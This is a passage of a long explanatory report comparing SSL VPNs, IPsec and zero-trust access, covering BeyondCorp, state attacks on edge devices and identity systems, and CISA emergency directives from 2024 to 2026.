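Fukuzawa (福澤, 2026), in *フォーティネットの「SSL-VPN廃止」 IPsec移行と脱VPN、それぞれの注意点を総ざらい*, reports on a Japanese webinar for users of Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls. A speaker argued that an attack before login is structurally difficult with IPsec, because the gateway discards packets that don't match its keys. This argument holds for an established tunnel but is weaker for the negotiation that sets one up, because an attacker can complete the key agreement just as an employee would. The attacker can then send a properly encrypted message that the gateway has to decrypt and read before it can reject him.

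### What the open standard adds

SSL VPNs use TLS, an open standard, but it covers only the encrypted connection. Each vendor designs its own login process and its own way of carrying traffic inside that connection, so researchers who examine one vendor's design learn little about the next. IKEv2 is a public standard, and specialists have been checking the same protocol for years. With IKEv2, an organisation can often use the VPN program built into its laptops, whichever company made the gateway.

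The standard governs the messages, not the program that reads them. It specifies where a field's length appears, but a programmer can still forget to check that length before copying the field. A vendor can therefore follow the standard fully and still write unsafe code.

NSM acknowledges that IPsec products can have flaws, but prefers them because they have a smaller attack surface and tolerate fewer configuration errors. The second reason is plausible, since two IPsec machines with mismatched settings typically fail to connect. However, they can still connect using weak settings if both allow them. @IT's *FortiGateの「SSL-VPN」機能、サポート終了迫る 廃止の理由、代替案は？* (2026), a report on the same Japanese webinar, quotes a speaker who warned against accepting the setup wizard's defaults because the list of algorithms can include old ones such as SHA-1. The NSA's advice, covered in SecurityWeek's *NSA Publishes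 Recommendations on Securing IPsec VPNs*, also calls for strong cryptography and regular checks for misconfiguration.

### The WatchGuard flaws and other counterexamples

In September 2025 WatchGuard disclosed CVE-2025-9242, a flaw in the program that handles IKEv2 on its Firebox firewalls. It let an attacker run code on the firewall without authenticating. The security company watchTowr analysed the program and found that it copied the identity from a client's message into a 520-byte buffer without checking the length. The program checked the client's certificate only after this copy. In November CISA added the flaw to KEV, its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities.

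In December 2025, WatchGuard disclosed CVE-2025-14733, another flaw of the same type in the same program. This time, attackers were already trying to exploit the flaw when the company published its fix. Both flaws affected remote access over IKEv2 and some IKEv2 links between offices. Deleting the vulnerable configuration did not always help, because a device could stay vulnerable if it still had another office link of a certain kind.

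A company that had followed Norway's advice by using a WatchGuard firewall would have been exposed to both flaws. This is consistent with the advice, which was about the likely number of flaws, but an attacker needs only one. WatchGuard's mistake, a missing length check, was as basic as many of those in SSL VPNs.

Other cases are weaker evidence against IPsec than they seem. TechRadar cites the Ivanti attacks as evidence that IPsec products have flaws too, but both of the January 2024 zero-days were in the gateway's web component. The Dutch NCSC's *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in Check Point Remote and Mobile Access VPN-producten* (2026) describes two authentication flaws that Check Point fixed in June 2026, both in the handling of IKEv1, the older key exchange protocol. Norway had specified IKEv2, and a gateway that no longer accepted IKEv1 would have been safe from both flaws.

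A few weeks after the Norwegian advice, Digi.no's *NSM øker farenivået etter sårbarhetsfunn* (2024) reported that NSM saw a raised danger, largely because of a serious flaw in Check Point's gateways. Attackers could use the flaw to read sensitive information from the device. Gateways set up for remote access over IPsec were among those affected, but the faulty code was in a web service on the same device. The instruction to block incoming TLS matters because moving users to IPsec would not have been enough unless the organisation also made that web service unreachable.

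A better protocol doesn't protect against stolen passwords either. The Irish NCSC's *Fortinet Fortibleed* (June 2026) warned of leaked credentials associated with about 74,000 Fortinet devices worldwide. The attackers had tried previously exposed passwords, guessed others and exploited known flaws. An attacker with a valid password can also use it over IPsec, unless the gateway requires something else the attacker doesn't have, such as a certificate. The certificate requirement is therefore one of the more valuable parts of Norway's advice.

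@IT writes that there have been hardly any reports of serious incidents involving IPsec. That fits the technical argument, but the record is biased. SSL VPNs spread widely during the pandemic, when companies had to connect many home workers quickly, so attackers had good reason to study them. If most companies move to IPsec, attackers will spend more time on IKEv2 programs and probably find more flaws like WatchGuard's. An intruder who takes over an IPsec gateway also gains much the same access as one who takes over an SSL VPN gateway.

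### When a network blocks IPsec

SSL VPNs became popular partly because they work almost everywhere. Their traffic normally uses port 443, the same as secure websites, which a hotel can hardly block without cutting its guests off from the web. IPsec normally uses UDP ports 500 and 4500, which some hotels, hospitals and corporate guest networks block, either deliberately or because the administrator allowed only web traffic.

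Where a network, such as a hotel's, blocks IPsec, Norway advises using 5G instead. This works well for an employee with good coverage and a company phone, but less well for someone in a basement or travelling where roaming is expensive. Another option is an extension of the IPsec standards that carries the traffic inside a TCP connection. The organisation can run it on a port that the hotel allows if both the gateway and the VPN program support it. The extension adds some code to the gateway but doesn't bring back the web portal.

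An organisation that keeps its SSL VPN as a fallback gains very little protection against zero-days, because an attacker can attack the fallback even if employees use it only twice a year. It would do better to let a few travellers lose their connection occasionally, or to open the portal only at agreed times and to known addresses.

Administrators changing a VPN also have to test the new settings and arrange downtime with users inside and outside the company, according to @IT. For those who can't switch soon, one speaker at the Japanese webinar proposed updating the firewall and limiting access to the hours when people need it. Administrators who use the VPN only for maintenance could go to the data centre in person. He also recommended blocking foreign traffic, but admitted that attackers can get around the block by using a server inside the country.

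### Fortinet removes the feature

Norway could only ask customers to replace SSL VPNs, but a vendor can remove the feature from its products. In April 2025 Fortinet announced that it was dropping SSL VPN tunnel mode from FortiOS, the operating system of its firewalls. Tunnel mode connects a whole laptop to the internal network, as in the example of the employee at home. FortiOS has no settings for it from version 7.6.3 onwards, and Fortinet directs customers to IPsec instead.

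Fortinet removed some web-based remote access but kept the mode in which users open internal applications through a browser, which it renamed "agentless VPN". A customer who exposes that portal to the internet still has a web server that strangers can reach.

Customers can also postpone the change by staying on FortiOS 7.4, an older version that still includes tunnel mode. Fortinet plans to stop ordinary bug fixes for it on 11 May 2027 and all support, including security patches, on 11 November 2028. Fukuzawa's article gives the 2027 date as the deadline for moving, but a company could keep receiving security patches for its SSL VPN for another eighteen months, until almost three years after the later of Norway's two deadlines.

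Some other vendors have not followed. SonicWall's *EU Radio Frequency Directive (RED) Cybersecurity Instruction Reference Guide* still explains how to set up an SSL VPN. It recommends restricting users to the hosts and services they need, and leaving management over the SSL VPN disabled unless absolutely necessary. It also instructs administrators to change the port number, which gives little protection against an attacker who scans all the ports.

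There is little evidence about adoption. About 400 people attended the Japanese webinar in April 2026, and 40% of those who answered a poll said they still used an SSL VPN on a gateway. The webinar was about replacing that feature, so the figure can't be generalised to all companies. In Sweden, Jönköping University announced in June 2026 that it had finished moving to IPsec (*New VPN Solution*, 2026). The university reconfigured its own computers automatically, but users had to change the settings on their phones and personal computers themselves.

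Norway's later experience doesn't show whether the advice worked. NSM has since raised the national cyber risk level to high, and its director said that successful operations against Norwegian organisations had tripled in six months. Trollheimsporten's *NSM hever det nasjonale cyberrisikonivået til høyt* gives no breakdown of how the attackers got in, so the increase could reflect slow migration away from SSL VPNs, attacks unrelated to VPNs, or more attackers.

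### What insurers' claims show

Cyber insurers can scan their customers' internet addresses to see what equipment they run, then compare this with their claims. The US insurer Coalition did this for 2023 and found that businesses with a Cisco ASA device exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim as those without one. Businesses with an exposed Fortinet device were about twice as likely to claim as those without one. At-Bay, another US insurer, reported in 2025 that customers with Cisco or Citrix SSL VPNs were nearly seven times as likely to suffer an attack as customers with no VPN that it could detect.

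These differences are large, but the comparisons are observational. A company with its own gateway is more likely to have servers in its own building, an older network and perhaps more employees, and each of these could lead to more claims. A proper comparison would match companies on these factors. The insurers also have a commercial interest in the results, since they sell security services alongside their policies and save money when customers remove risky equipment. The figures are still useful evidence, because insurers lose money if they misjudge risk, but they should be independently confirmed.

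The claims come mostly from criminal attacks such as ransomware, and many of those start with a stolen password or a flaw that the customer could have patched. Japanese police data cited by Fukuzawa fit the same pattern, as attackers got in through VPN devices in about 60% of ransomware infections between 2022 and 2025. A spy who copies documents through a zero-day may never cause a claim, because the victim may not notice. The ratios therefore can't be used to estimate the risk from state groups.

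They are also weak evidence about Norway's particular choice, because Coalition and At-Bay compared companies that had certain devices with companies that did not, rather than SSL VPNs with IPsec. A business that switches protocols but keeps its Cisco firewall on the internet would still count as exposed in Coalition's comparison. If the VPN itself causes much of the extra risk, the figures are a better argument for having no VPN gateway than for switching protocols.

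## Google's replacement of the VPN with zero-trust access

In the early 2010s Google began rebuilding the way its employees reach internal applications, so that all of them could work from any network without a VPN. It named the project BeyondCorp and has described it in a series of papers since 2014. Google grants or refuses each request based on the identity of the user and the device, and gives a computer no extra trust for being inside the company's network. This general approach is now known as zero-trust access.

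### Operation Aurora

In January 2010 Google announced that an attack originating in China had reached its corporate systems and that the intruders had stolen intellectual property. According to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), the company detected the attack in mid-December 2009 and found that it had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. One of the attackers' main aims seems to have been to access the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, but they got into only two accounts and did not see the text of any messages. The operation became known as Aurora.

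The attackers began by exploiting a flaw in Internet Explorer (The Washington Times, 2010), not a VPN gateway, so the intrusion presumably started on an employee's computer. In most companies at the time, an office computer could connect directly to internal services because it was on the right network, and so could any malware on it. Aurora is therefore a good argument against trusting the internal network, but weak evidence that VPN appliances are dangerous.

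Later accounts link BeyondCorp to Aurora more strongly than Google's own papers do. In 2010 Google wrote only that it had used what it learned to improve its infrastructure. *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a web page about the BeyondCorp model, presents the project as a response to Aurora. SiliconANGLE (2018) reported that Google no longer trusted traditional network controls after the hack. But Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams (2019), in *How Google adopted BeyondCorp*, date the change of mind to 2011 and do not mention Aurora. They write that more employees were working outside the office, contractors needed only a few internal applications, and infected laptops regularly entered the perimeter. Aurora was probably the biggest security shock, but Google had other reasons to change.

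Other companies were making similar changes. Andy Ellis, then head of security at the internet company Akamai, said in the Berkman Klein Center's *9 Years After* (2019) that Akamai had taken nine years to work out what it wanted and achieve it.

### How one request gets through

Suppose a Google employee in a hotel wants to open an internal bug tracker, a website that lists software faults. Google already has a record of her laptop in an inventory that merges data from more than 15 sources and typically takes in about three million changes a day (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016, *BeyondCorp*). The laptop holds a certificate, an electronic identity document with a matching private key. The inventory uses the certificate as the laptop's permanent identifier.

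At first, Google trusted any device with a valid certificate. Google (2019) explained that this was too crude, because devices need different levels of protection and their condition changes after they receive the certificate. Google therefore added the Trust Inferer, a program that reads the inventory and gives each device a trust tier. For a high tier, a laptop might need an encrypted disk, working management software, the latest security patches and consistent records across all sources. A laptop without a critical patch may be able to reach only the services that repair it.

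When the employee types the bug tracker's address, public DNS directs her browser to the access proxy, which is Google's policy enforcement point. Her laptop sets up a TLS session with the proxy and proves that it holds the private key for its certificate. According to *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016), an attacker cannot copy the key to another machine if it is stored in a security chip.

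The proxy must also verify who is using the laptop. If the employee has not logged in recently, the proxy sends her browser to Google's single sign-on page, where she enters her password and a second factor. The system behind this page, called the identity provider, then gives her browser a signed token that proves she has logged in, and the browser sends the token to the proxy.

The proxy then queries a central program, the Access Control Engine, which decides whether to allow access. Each application has a minimum trust tier, and the laptop's tier must be at least that high. The engine also applies company-wide rules, such as a ban on submitting source code from low-tier devices, and rules for each application, such as which contractors may use it. The first matching rule determines the result, as in a traditional firewall.

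If the request is approved, the proxy removes the login credential and forwards the rest to the bug tracker. The proxy and the tracker authenticate each other and encrypt their connection. The tracker can still apply its own finer rules, such as who may edit a particular entry. The proxy logs the request and the decision. The employee's next click goes through the same check, but she doesn't have to log in again.

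Employees in Google offices also go through the proxy, because the network for staff computers gives no direct access to the servers. A stranger who enters the bug tracker's address reaches only the proxy, even though *BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014) described the plan as moving Google's corporate applications to the internet. An employee who passes the check gets access to one application, whereas a VPN gateway would have given her laptop an address on the internal network.

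### Years of migration

Many programs at Google depended on direct access from the office network, so the company could not simply switch that access off. *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google built a second network from which computers could reach the servers only through access gateways, then moved computers to it in stages.

To find out what would break, engineers ran a simulator on employees' computers while they were still on the old network. The simulator recorded each connection that the new network would have blocked. If it would have blocked none, Google's software moved the computer to the new network automatically. Otherwise, engineers could see from the records which application they had to fix. Osborn and colleagues write that the search also found services that were still running after Google had supposedly shut them down.

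Google took years to introduce certificate checks across its office network, and several more before it could use trust tiers to decide which network a device joined. Progress was much faster once the web applications were behind the proxy. Within a year of starting to move computers automatically, Google had over half of them on the new network. It later moved every computer by default, one site at a time, except those of people whose jobs depended on an application that engineers had not yet fixed.

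Applications that run in a browser were the easiest to move. Google prefers them wherever possible, which Peck and colleagues acknowledge is unusual. Shared network drives were harder because their protocol lacked strong encryption and authentication, so Google moved employees' home folders to their own disks and backed them up to the cloud. Some computer-aided design programs relied so heavily on the shared drives that they needed special solutions. Java programs that open their own connections and desktop software that has to contact a licence server also caused trouble.

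For programs that needed many or unpredictable ports, engineers built an encrypted tunnel. It resembles a VPN, but the proxy first checks the user and the device, and the tunnel leads only to the servers and ports the program needs. Google also allowed temporary exceptions, each with a named owner and an expiry date so that none would become permanent unnoticed.

BeyondCorp initially accounted for 0.8% of the issues that Google's technical support handled, and later for 0.3%. Peck and colleagues estimate that the time employees saved easily outweighed the cost of the project, but they publish no figures for either. Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues (2017) found in *BeyondCorp 5* that new employees kept asking for VPN access out of habit.

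Few organisations have Google's engineering resources, and many have far more old desktop software. They can still move their web applications first, which reduces the number of people who need the VPN. But a gateway that stays on the internet for a handful of design programs gives attackers the same opening as an SSL VPN kept as a fallback.

### NIST's definitions and the 2024 guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the standard definitions of zero trust and zero-trust architecture in August 2020, in Special Publication 800-207. The publication defines zero trust as a collection of concepts meant to "minimize uncertainty in enforcing accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the organisation treats as already compromised. Least privilege means giving each user only the access that a task requires. A zero-trust architecture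 is an organisation's security plan based on these concepts, covering components, workflows and access policies.

NIST divides zero-trust access control among three components. A policy engine decides whether to grant access, a policy administrator sets up or cuts off the connection, and a policy enforcement point carries the traffic or blocks it. In its 2023 order on management interfaces, CISA prefers an enforcement point of this kind. At Google, the Access Control Engine makes the decision and the access proxy enforces it.

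NIST calls the area behind an enforcement point an implicit trust zone and compares it to an airport boarding area, where everyone has passed the same security check and nobody checks them again. A VPN gateway also checks people at the entrance, but the zone behind it may be the whole internal network. The aim of zero trust is to make the zone as small as possible, ideally a single application.

In June 2024 CISA, the FBI and agencies from Canada and New Zealand published *Modern Approaches to Network Access Security*, in which they urged businesses of all sizes to move from traditional VPNs towards zero trust and the related services secure service edge (SSE) and secure access service edge (SASE). SSE is a group of cloud services that filter web traffic, control the use of cloud applications and give users access to internal ones. SASE combines these with the network connections between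 an organisation's sites. The guidance came a month after Norway's advice on SSL VPNs but, unlike that advice, set no date for the change.

### Products sold as zero trust

NIST's definition describes a plan, not a product, but vendors sell many products under the name zero trust network access (ZTNA). Akamai's *Modernizing Public Sector Network Access Beyond Legacy VPNs*, for instance, presents such a service to US public bodies as a replacement for slow VPN hardware. Google also sells parts of its own system, and promoted them in *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN*. The BeyondCorp papers are the best first-hand account of the project, but they come from Google, which profits if others copy it.

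ap Verlag's *Zugriffskontrolle via ZTAA* advises buyers to specify the access rules they need and ignore the label. It notes that NIST has documented 19 example implementations without recommending any of them for every organisation. Germany's federal cyber security agency, the BSI, expects zero trust to be a long project with permanent running costs.

Products sold as zero-trust access can differ greatly in what they leave open to the internet. With many cloud services, the customer installs a connector, a small program inside its network that opens an outgoing connection to the vendor. The employee's laptop also connects to the vendor, which checks the user and the device and then joins the two connections. The customer's firewall needs no open incoming port, so someone scanning the customer's addresses finds no gateway to attack.

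Other zero-trust products use a gateway that the customer operates, which may share code with an ordinary VPN. CVE-2025-0282, which attackers used to take over Ivanti's VPN gateways, was also present in the gateways of Ivanti's zero-trust product. The zero-trust product's design reduced the risk. Ivanti said that attackers could not exploit the flaw on those gateways in normal operation, only on one that a customer had created but not yet connected to its controller.

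### What a stranger can still reach

The main objection to zero trust is that the access proxy and identity provider have to be on the internet, so they become the obvious targets once the VPN gateway is gone.

Cittadini and colleagues explain that Google's proxy accepts a TLS session even from a device without a valid certificate so that it can show the user a helpful error page. A stranger can therefore complete the TLS setup and send a web request that the proxy has to read, much as with an SSL VPN. Google could reject such devices earlier, but the proxy would still have to process their opening messages. Anyone can also open the sign-on page.

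An attacker who took over the proxy could read the traffic between employees and applications, because the proxy decrypts it. Applications also rely on the proxy to check each request, so the attacker could try to send requests in the name of any employee. An application's own rules would still limit requests to what that employee was allowed to do, but they would not reveal that someone else had sent them.

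Researchers have found serious flaws in the commercial equivalents. In August 2025 the security company AmberWolf presented its work on three of these products at the DEF CON hacker conference. Zscaler's servers did not properly verify the signature on login statements from a customer's identity provider. An attacker could therefore forge a statement naming a real employee and log in as that person without a password.

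All of a Netskope customer's installations shared a value called the OrgKey, which the customer could not replace if it leaked. An attacker who had the key could register a device in an employee's name. The researchers also found a fixed key built into the software of Check Point's Perimeter 81 that opened a server holding customers' logs. Some logs contained material an attacker could use to log in.

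These mistakes are as basic as the missing length checks in VPN appliances. However, an attacker who exploits the Zscaler flaw gets an employee's access to applications rather than control of a machine at the edge of the network. That may still be serious if the employee has wide access. AmberWolf showed that the flaws exist, but not that states have used them. Netskope knew that people had exploited the OrgKey problem, but described them as bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in return for a reward.

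### Forged and stolen tokens

State hackers have attacked the login system itself, sometimes without needing a flaw in a proxy. An identity provider signs each token with a private key, and an application checks the signature with the matching public key. Anyone who gets the private key can create a valid token for any user without a password or second factor.

In 2023, a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into email accounts using a 2016 Microsoft signing key meant for consumer accounts. Microsoft's email service also accepted tokens signed with that key for company and government accounts, because of a mistake in how it checked them. From May the attackers read mail at more than 20 organisations, and took about 60,000 messages from the US State Department alone. The department noticed in June, with the help of detailed logs that Microsoft then charged extra for. The Cyber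 Safety Review Board, a panel set up by the US government, later concluded that the intrusion was preventable. Microsoft still could not establish how the group had obtained the key.

The victims could not have prevented this by closing or replacing their VPN gateways, because the mail was in Microsoft's cloud. Stronger logins would not have helped either, because the attackers skipped the login. An organisation that uses an outside identity provider depends on how securely that provider stores its own keys.

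An attacker can also steal a genuine token. In December 2025 the security company CrowdStrike described how Warp Panda, a Chinese group that usually enters through edge devices, got into a victim's Microsoft 365 accounts. The group probably copied users' browser files, which contain the tokens that keep them logged in. It sent these tokens to Microsoft through malware on the victim's network, so the traffic came from a familiar location. Since the users had already passed the second-factor check, Microsoft's service did not require it again. In at least one case the group registered its own authenticator device to keep its access after the token expired.

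Removing the edge device might have denied Warp Panda its usual starting point, but criminals also collect tokens with infostealers, malware that copies saved logins from infected computers. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) reports that the stolen data includes tokens and keys for AI services that others can reuse in the same way.

Companies that run their own token services face a similar threat. Jones (2026), in *Chinese espionage group targets critical flaw in VMware vCenter*, reports that a group called Armory Castle started with a zero-day in BeyondTrust Remote Support, which technicians use to work on computers remotely. According to Network Security Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Exploit Critical VMware vCenter Zero-Day to Gain Admin Access*, the group then took over vCenter's token service and used malware that forges logins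 and bypasses the second factor. Victims have to replace the signing keys as well as install the patch, because stolen keys still work after patching.

### Fewer places to patch

Supporters of zero trust accept that the proxy is reachable from the internet. They argue that an organisation can defend one well-maintained proxy better than many gateways, and that its operator can fix it for everyone at once.

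The evidence for the speed of repair is fairly good. When a zero-day appeared in third-party plug-ins for the Chrome browser, Google added a rule that sent employees with an outdated version to a page with update instructions. According to Cittadini and colleagues, the rule took effect across the company within 30 minutes. This is Google's own account of a single case, and the rule protected employees only after Google knew about the flaw.

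Central patching helps most when the flaw is in a part the vendor runs. Zscaler could correct its signature check on its own servers, without waiting for each customer to install an update. But Netskope's customers had to change a setting themselves, and about a year after the company disclosed the problem, AmberWolf still found many who had not.

There is much less evidence that these services have fewer flaws in the first place. Public lists of vulnerabilities mainly cover software that customers install, and vendors often fix flaws in their own cloud services without publishing an entry. Cloud services would therefore look better in these lists even if their code were no safer. A flaw in a shared service may also expose thousands of customers until the vendor finds it, whereas an attacker has to break into separate gateways one at a time.

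### Keys that cannot leave the laptop

An attacker can use a copied token on another machine because the token alone grants access. If the proxy also requires proof of a private key held in the laptop's security chip, the copy won't work elsewhere. The same check could stop a forged token, since the attacker would have a valid user name but no approved device.

Google's system checks a device inventory as well as certificates. Cittadini and colleagues write that an attacker who stole the key Google uses to issue device certificates would not gain control, because the proxy does not trust a new certificate until the inventory lists the device. Under that design, an attacker with a stolen signing key like Storm-0558's would still have had to get past the inventory, though no published case has tested this.

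Hardware protection for the login has a better record. In 2018 Google told the journalist Brian Krebs that nobody had successfully phished the work account of any of its more than 85,000 employees since early 2017, when it began to require physical security keys. Phishing means tricking someone into entering their login on a fake page, and a security key prevents it because the key works only with the real site. The result is impressive, but it comes from Google itself and doesn't cover tokens stolen after login.

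Device keys are hard to use on every device. In 2016 Google's phones relied on an identifier reported by their software instead of a certificate, and employees had to restart their browsers whenever a laptop's certificate changed. Storing the key in a chip also doesn't stop an intruder who works through the employee's own laptop, because the laptop will use the key to authenticate his connections.

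Programs that log in by themselves are another gap, because they often have no laptop or security key. In October 2026 Microsoft described how the Chinese-aligned group Storm-0940 compromised application identities connected to the software supplier ConnectWise. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* reports that the group tried to sign in to the cloud environments of more than 2,250 customers. Most of these attempts are not confirmed breaches, but Microsoft found added credentials or changed permissions in some environments. ConnectWise could disable its own connections but could not tell what the intruders had left behind at each customer.

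### After an intruder gets in

Zero trust also greatly limits what an intruder can reach. In the PHP2Shell attack, the intruders used one firewall as a tunnel to a management server that had no connection to the internet. On a network like Google's, an infected laptop could have reached such a server only through the proxy, as a user with permission to administer firewalls.

An intruder on an employee's computer could still use whatever that employee can use, but could not search the network for other machines to attack. This limit follows from BeyondCorp's design and is the part of it that deals most directly with Aurora. The protection is weaker if the attacker controls the proxy, which has connections to every application behind it. Google reduces that risk with rules inside the applications, so the protection depends on how carefully each team writes them.

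Published results are scarce. Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *Going Beyond Zero*, write that BeyondCorp has made Google's users safer, but they give no count of intrusions before and after, and no example of an attacker the system stopped. A fair test would compare similar organisations with and without zero trust, on measures including how far intruders got.

Google now considers access to a whole application too broad. In July 2026 Adkins and Ramamoorthy announced Beyond Zero, a system that decides whether to allow each action, such as reading one document, and can require further proof or contain a user when the action looks risky. Part of the reason is that companies now run AI agents with access to internal systems. InfoQ (2026) quotes a comment that checking every action seemed excessive until millions of agents joined hundreds of thousands of workers. Adkins and Ramamoorthy say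 early versions detect misuse of access better, but they have not yet published measurements.

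## US orders to unplug, replace and patch edge devices, 2024 to 2026

US federal agencies still run VPN gateways and firewalls from outside vendors. When attackers start breaking into these devices, agencies need a faster response than rebuilding their networks, which took Google many years. CISA can issue an emergency directive ordering civilian agencies to act within days. It can also set lasting rules through a binding operational directive, as it did in 2023 for management interfaces. It used both kinds of directive on edge devices between January 2024 and June 2026.

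### Ivanti: from mitigation to disconnection

When two zero-days in Ivanti's VPN gateways became public on 10 January 2024, Ivanti had no patch. As a mitigation, it gave customers a configuration file to load onto the gateway that blocked the requests used in the attack. On 19 January CISA issued Emergency Directive 24-01, which required agencies to apply the mitigation, report signs of compromise, remove compromised gateways from their networks, and install each update within 48 hours of its release (CISA, 2024).

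The mitigation left the faulty code in place and only blocked the known ways of reaching it. Duo's *CISA Federal Agencies Must Disconnect Vulnerable Ivanti Appliances* reports that some attackers soon found a way around it. Ivanti also postponed its patches and discovered a third flaw that attackers were already using.

On 31 January, the day the first patches came out, CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* replaced part of its order. It gave agencies until 11:59 pm on Friday 2 February to disconnect every Ivanti Connect Secure gateway and Ivanti Policy Secure, a related product that controls which devices may join a network. SecurityWeek's *CISA Sets 48-Hour Deadline for Removal of Insecure Ivanti Products* called the move unprecedented.

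CISA told agencies to do more than install the new patches, because a patch does not remove an intruder who has already used the flaw. Attackers had been collecting passwords and installing web shells on the gateways, and some had moved further into networks unnoticed. Ivanti supplied an integrity checker, which looks for changed or unexpected files on the gateway, but some intruders had hidden evidence of their activity well enough to limit its usefulness. An agency therefore could not be sure that a gateway was clean, even if the checker found nothing.

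Before reconnecting a gateway, an agency had to export its settings, reset it to its factory state, rebuild it with a supported software version, and reload the settings. It then had to replace every certificate, key and password that the gateway had held or exposed, including the passwords of service accounts the gateway used to check logins against other systems. Reloading the old settings saved administrators a lot of work, but it could also restore an intruder's changes.

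Agencies also had to assume that attackers had compromised the domain accounts associated with the gateways. By 1 March they had to reset the passwords of accounts on their own servers twice and cancel Kerberos tickets, which Windows networks use as proof of login. The second reset matters most for the account whose key protects those tickets. Active Directory still accepts that account's previous key after one reset, so an attacker who had copied the key could keep forging tickets.

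CISA's *Supplemental Direction V2* (2024), issued on 9 February, gave agencies that had already rebuilt and reconnected their Ivanti gateways until 12 February to update them again. At the end of the month, CISA warned that in its laboratory tests an attacker could keep full control of a gateway even after a factory reset. Ivanti replied that it knew of no case where this had happened to a customer.

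Disconnection was the only one of these steps that protected agencies against flaws nobody had found yet. But the order came about eight weeks after attackers started using the first two zero-days in early December 2023.

### The breach of CISA's own gateway

CISA used an Ivanti gateway for its Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a website where chemical plants submitted information about their security. Between 23 and 26 January 2024 an intruder broke into the gateway, installed a web shell and used it several times over two days. CISA took the system offline and found no evidence that the intruder had copied data or moved beyond the gateway. It still notified the people and plants whose information could have been at risk.

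The first version of Emergency Directive 24-01 had given agencies until the end of 22 January to apply the mitigation, so the intrusion at CISA began a day after CISA's own deadline. The dates alone do not show whether CISA had missed the deadline or the intruder had bypassed the mitigation. In either case, CISA could not keep its own gateway safe while it stayed connected, even though it had written the order and presumably understood the threat as well as anyone in government.

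CISA said the data was encrypted and the intruder's access did not reveal the keys. If that is right, the encryption and the separation between the gateway and the application protected the chemical plants' information after the gateway failed.

### The Cisco ASA order of September 2025

On 25 September 2025 CISA issued Emergency Directive 25-03 on Cisco's ASA and Firepower firewalls. Attackers were combining two zero-days in the firewalls' VPN web server. CVE-2025-20362 let anyone open pages that should require a login, and CVE-2025-20333 let a logged-in VPN user run code with full control of the device. Together they let an attacker take over the firewall without a password. Cisco attributed the attacks to the group behind the 2024 ASA campaign. Norway had warned about that campaign before advising organisations to drop SSL VPNs.

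CISA wanted agencies to look for intruders before changing anything. Agencies had to list all their ASA and Firepower devices. By the end of Friday 26 September, they also had to collect core dumps (copies of a device's memory) from every internet-facing ASA hardware device and send them to CISA. If a core dump showed signs of compromise, the agency had to disconnect the device but leave it switched on, because much of the evidence is held only in memory and is lost when the power goes off.

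Among devices without signs of compromise, agencies had to permanently disconnect ASA models by 30 September 2025 if their support ended on or before that date. On ASA models supported until August 2026, they had to install Cisco's updates by 26 September and any later update within 48 hours. The same update deadlines applied to Firepower devices and virtual ASA firewalls. Every agency had to send CISA a complete inventory and an account of what it had done by 2 October.

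The attackers had changed the program that starts some older firewalls, so their malware survived restarts and software updates. Cisco saw this only on models without Secure Boot, a feature that checks the startup software for tampering. Replacing an old firewall with a newer model therefore made it harder for an intruder to stay, even though newer models had the same zero-day flaws.

A few weeks later, in October 2025, CISA issued another order after state-backed hackers stole source code and details of undisclosed flaws from F5, whose BIG-IP products distribute and filter traffic to servers. No one had yet reported an attack using the stolen material. According to FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), the order covered several BIG-IP software products and any F5 hardware that had reached the end of support. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for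 federal use, asked providers to look for these products in their own systems. Agencies also had to check whether the devices' management interfaces were reachable from the internet. If one was, the hackers could attack it once they had turned a stolen flaw into working code.

### A Cisco zero-day that attackers used for about three years

The next emergency concerned Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN (software-defined wide-area network), software that connects an organisation's offices over ordinary internet lines. Each office has a router, and a central controller sets where the routers send traffic and how they encrypt it. Controllers and routers are supposed to verify each other's identity before they exchange instructions.

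CVE-2026-20127 was a flaw in that identity check. Attackers used it to add a rogue peer, a device of their own that the network accepted as one of its components (The Hacker News, *Cisco SD-WAN Zero-Day CVE-2026-20127 Exploited Since 2023 for Admin Access*, 2026). They could then log in with high privileges and reconfigure the whole network. Cisco rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity when it published fixes on 25 February 2026.

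The attackers still lacked root access, which is complete control of the controller. To get it, they used the controller's update function to install an older software version, exploited a 2022 flaw in that version, and then restored the original version. Owners who had already patched the flaw were therefore still vulnerable to it. The attackers also deleted logs and command histories.

Help Net Security's *Threat actor leveraged Cisco SD-WAN zero-day since 2023 (CVE-2026-20127)* (2026) reports that Cisco's researchers traced exploitation of the flaw back to 2023, so no patching deadline could have protected agencies in the years before it was discovered. The Australian Signals Directorate had reported the flaw to Cisco.

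CISA issued Emergency Directive 26-03 on the same day as the fixes. It told agencies to list their Cisco SD-WAN systems, save copies of the systems and their logs, install the fixes, hunt for intruders and follow Cisco's hardening guide. Computer Weekly's *Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN users targeted in series of cyber attacks* gives the first deadline as just before midnight on Thursday 26 February and the patching deadline as 5 pm the next day. Cisco expected to release the fix for one of the affected branches, 20.9, that Friday, so agencies on that branch would have had at most a few hours to install it.

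The order also dealt with the deleted logs. According to SC Media's *CISA alerts exploitation of Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN vulnerability*, agencies had to store logs outside the devices and rebuild any system where an attacker had gained root access, with deadlines running to 23 March. FedRAMP's *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026) gave cloud providers until 27 February to report. On 11 March, CISA (2026) required further actions and another report.

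Restricting access would have helped, as it did for Palo Alto's management pages. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Critical vulnerability affecting Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN*, the systems at risk were those with management or control services exposed to the internet. Hiding a controller is harder than hiding an administration page, because routers in distant offices must connect to the controller. But offices move far less often than employees, so many organisations could accept connections only from their offices' known addresses.

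### The reported link to Volt Typhoon

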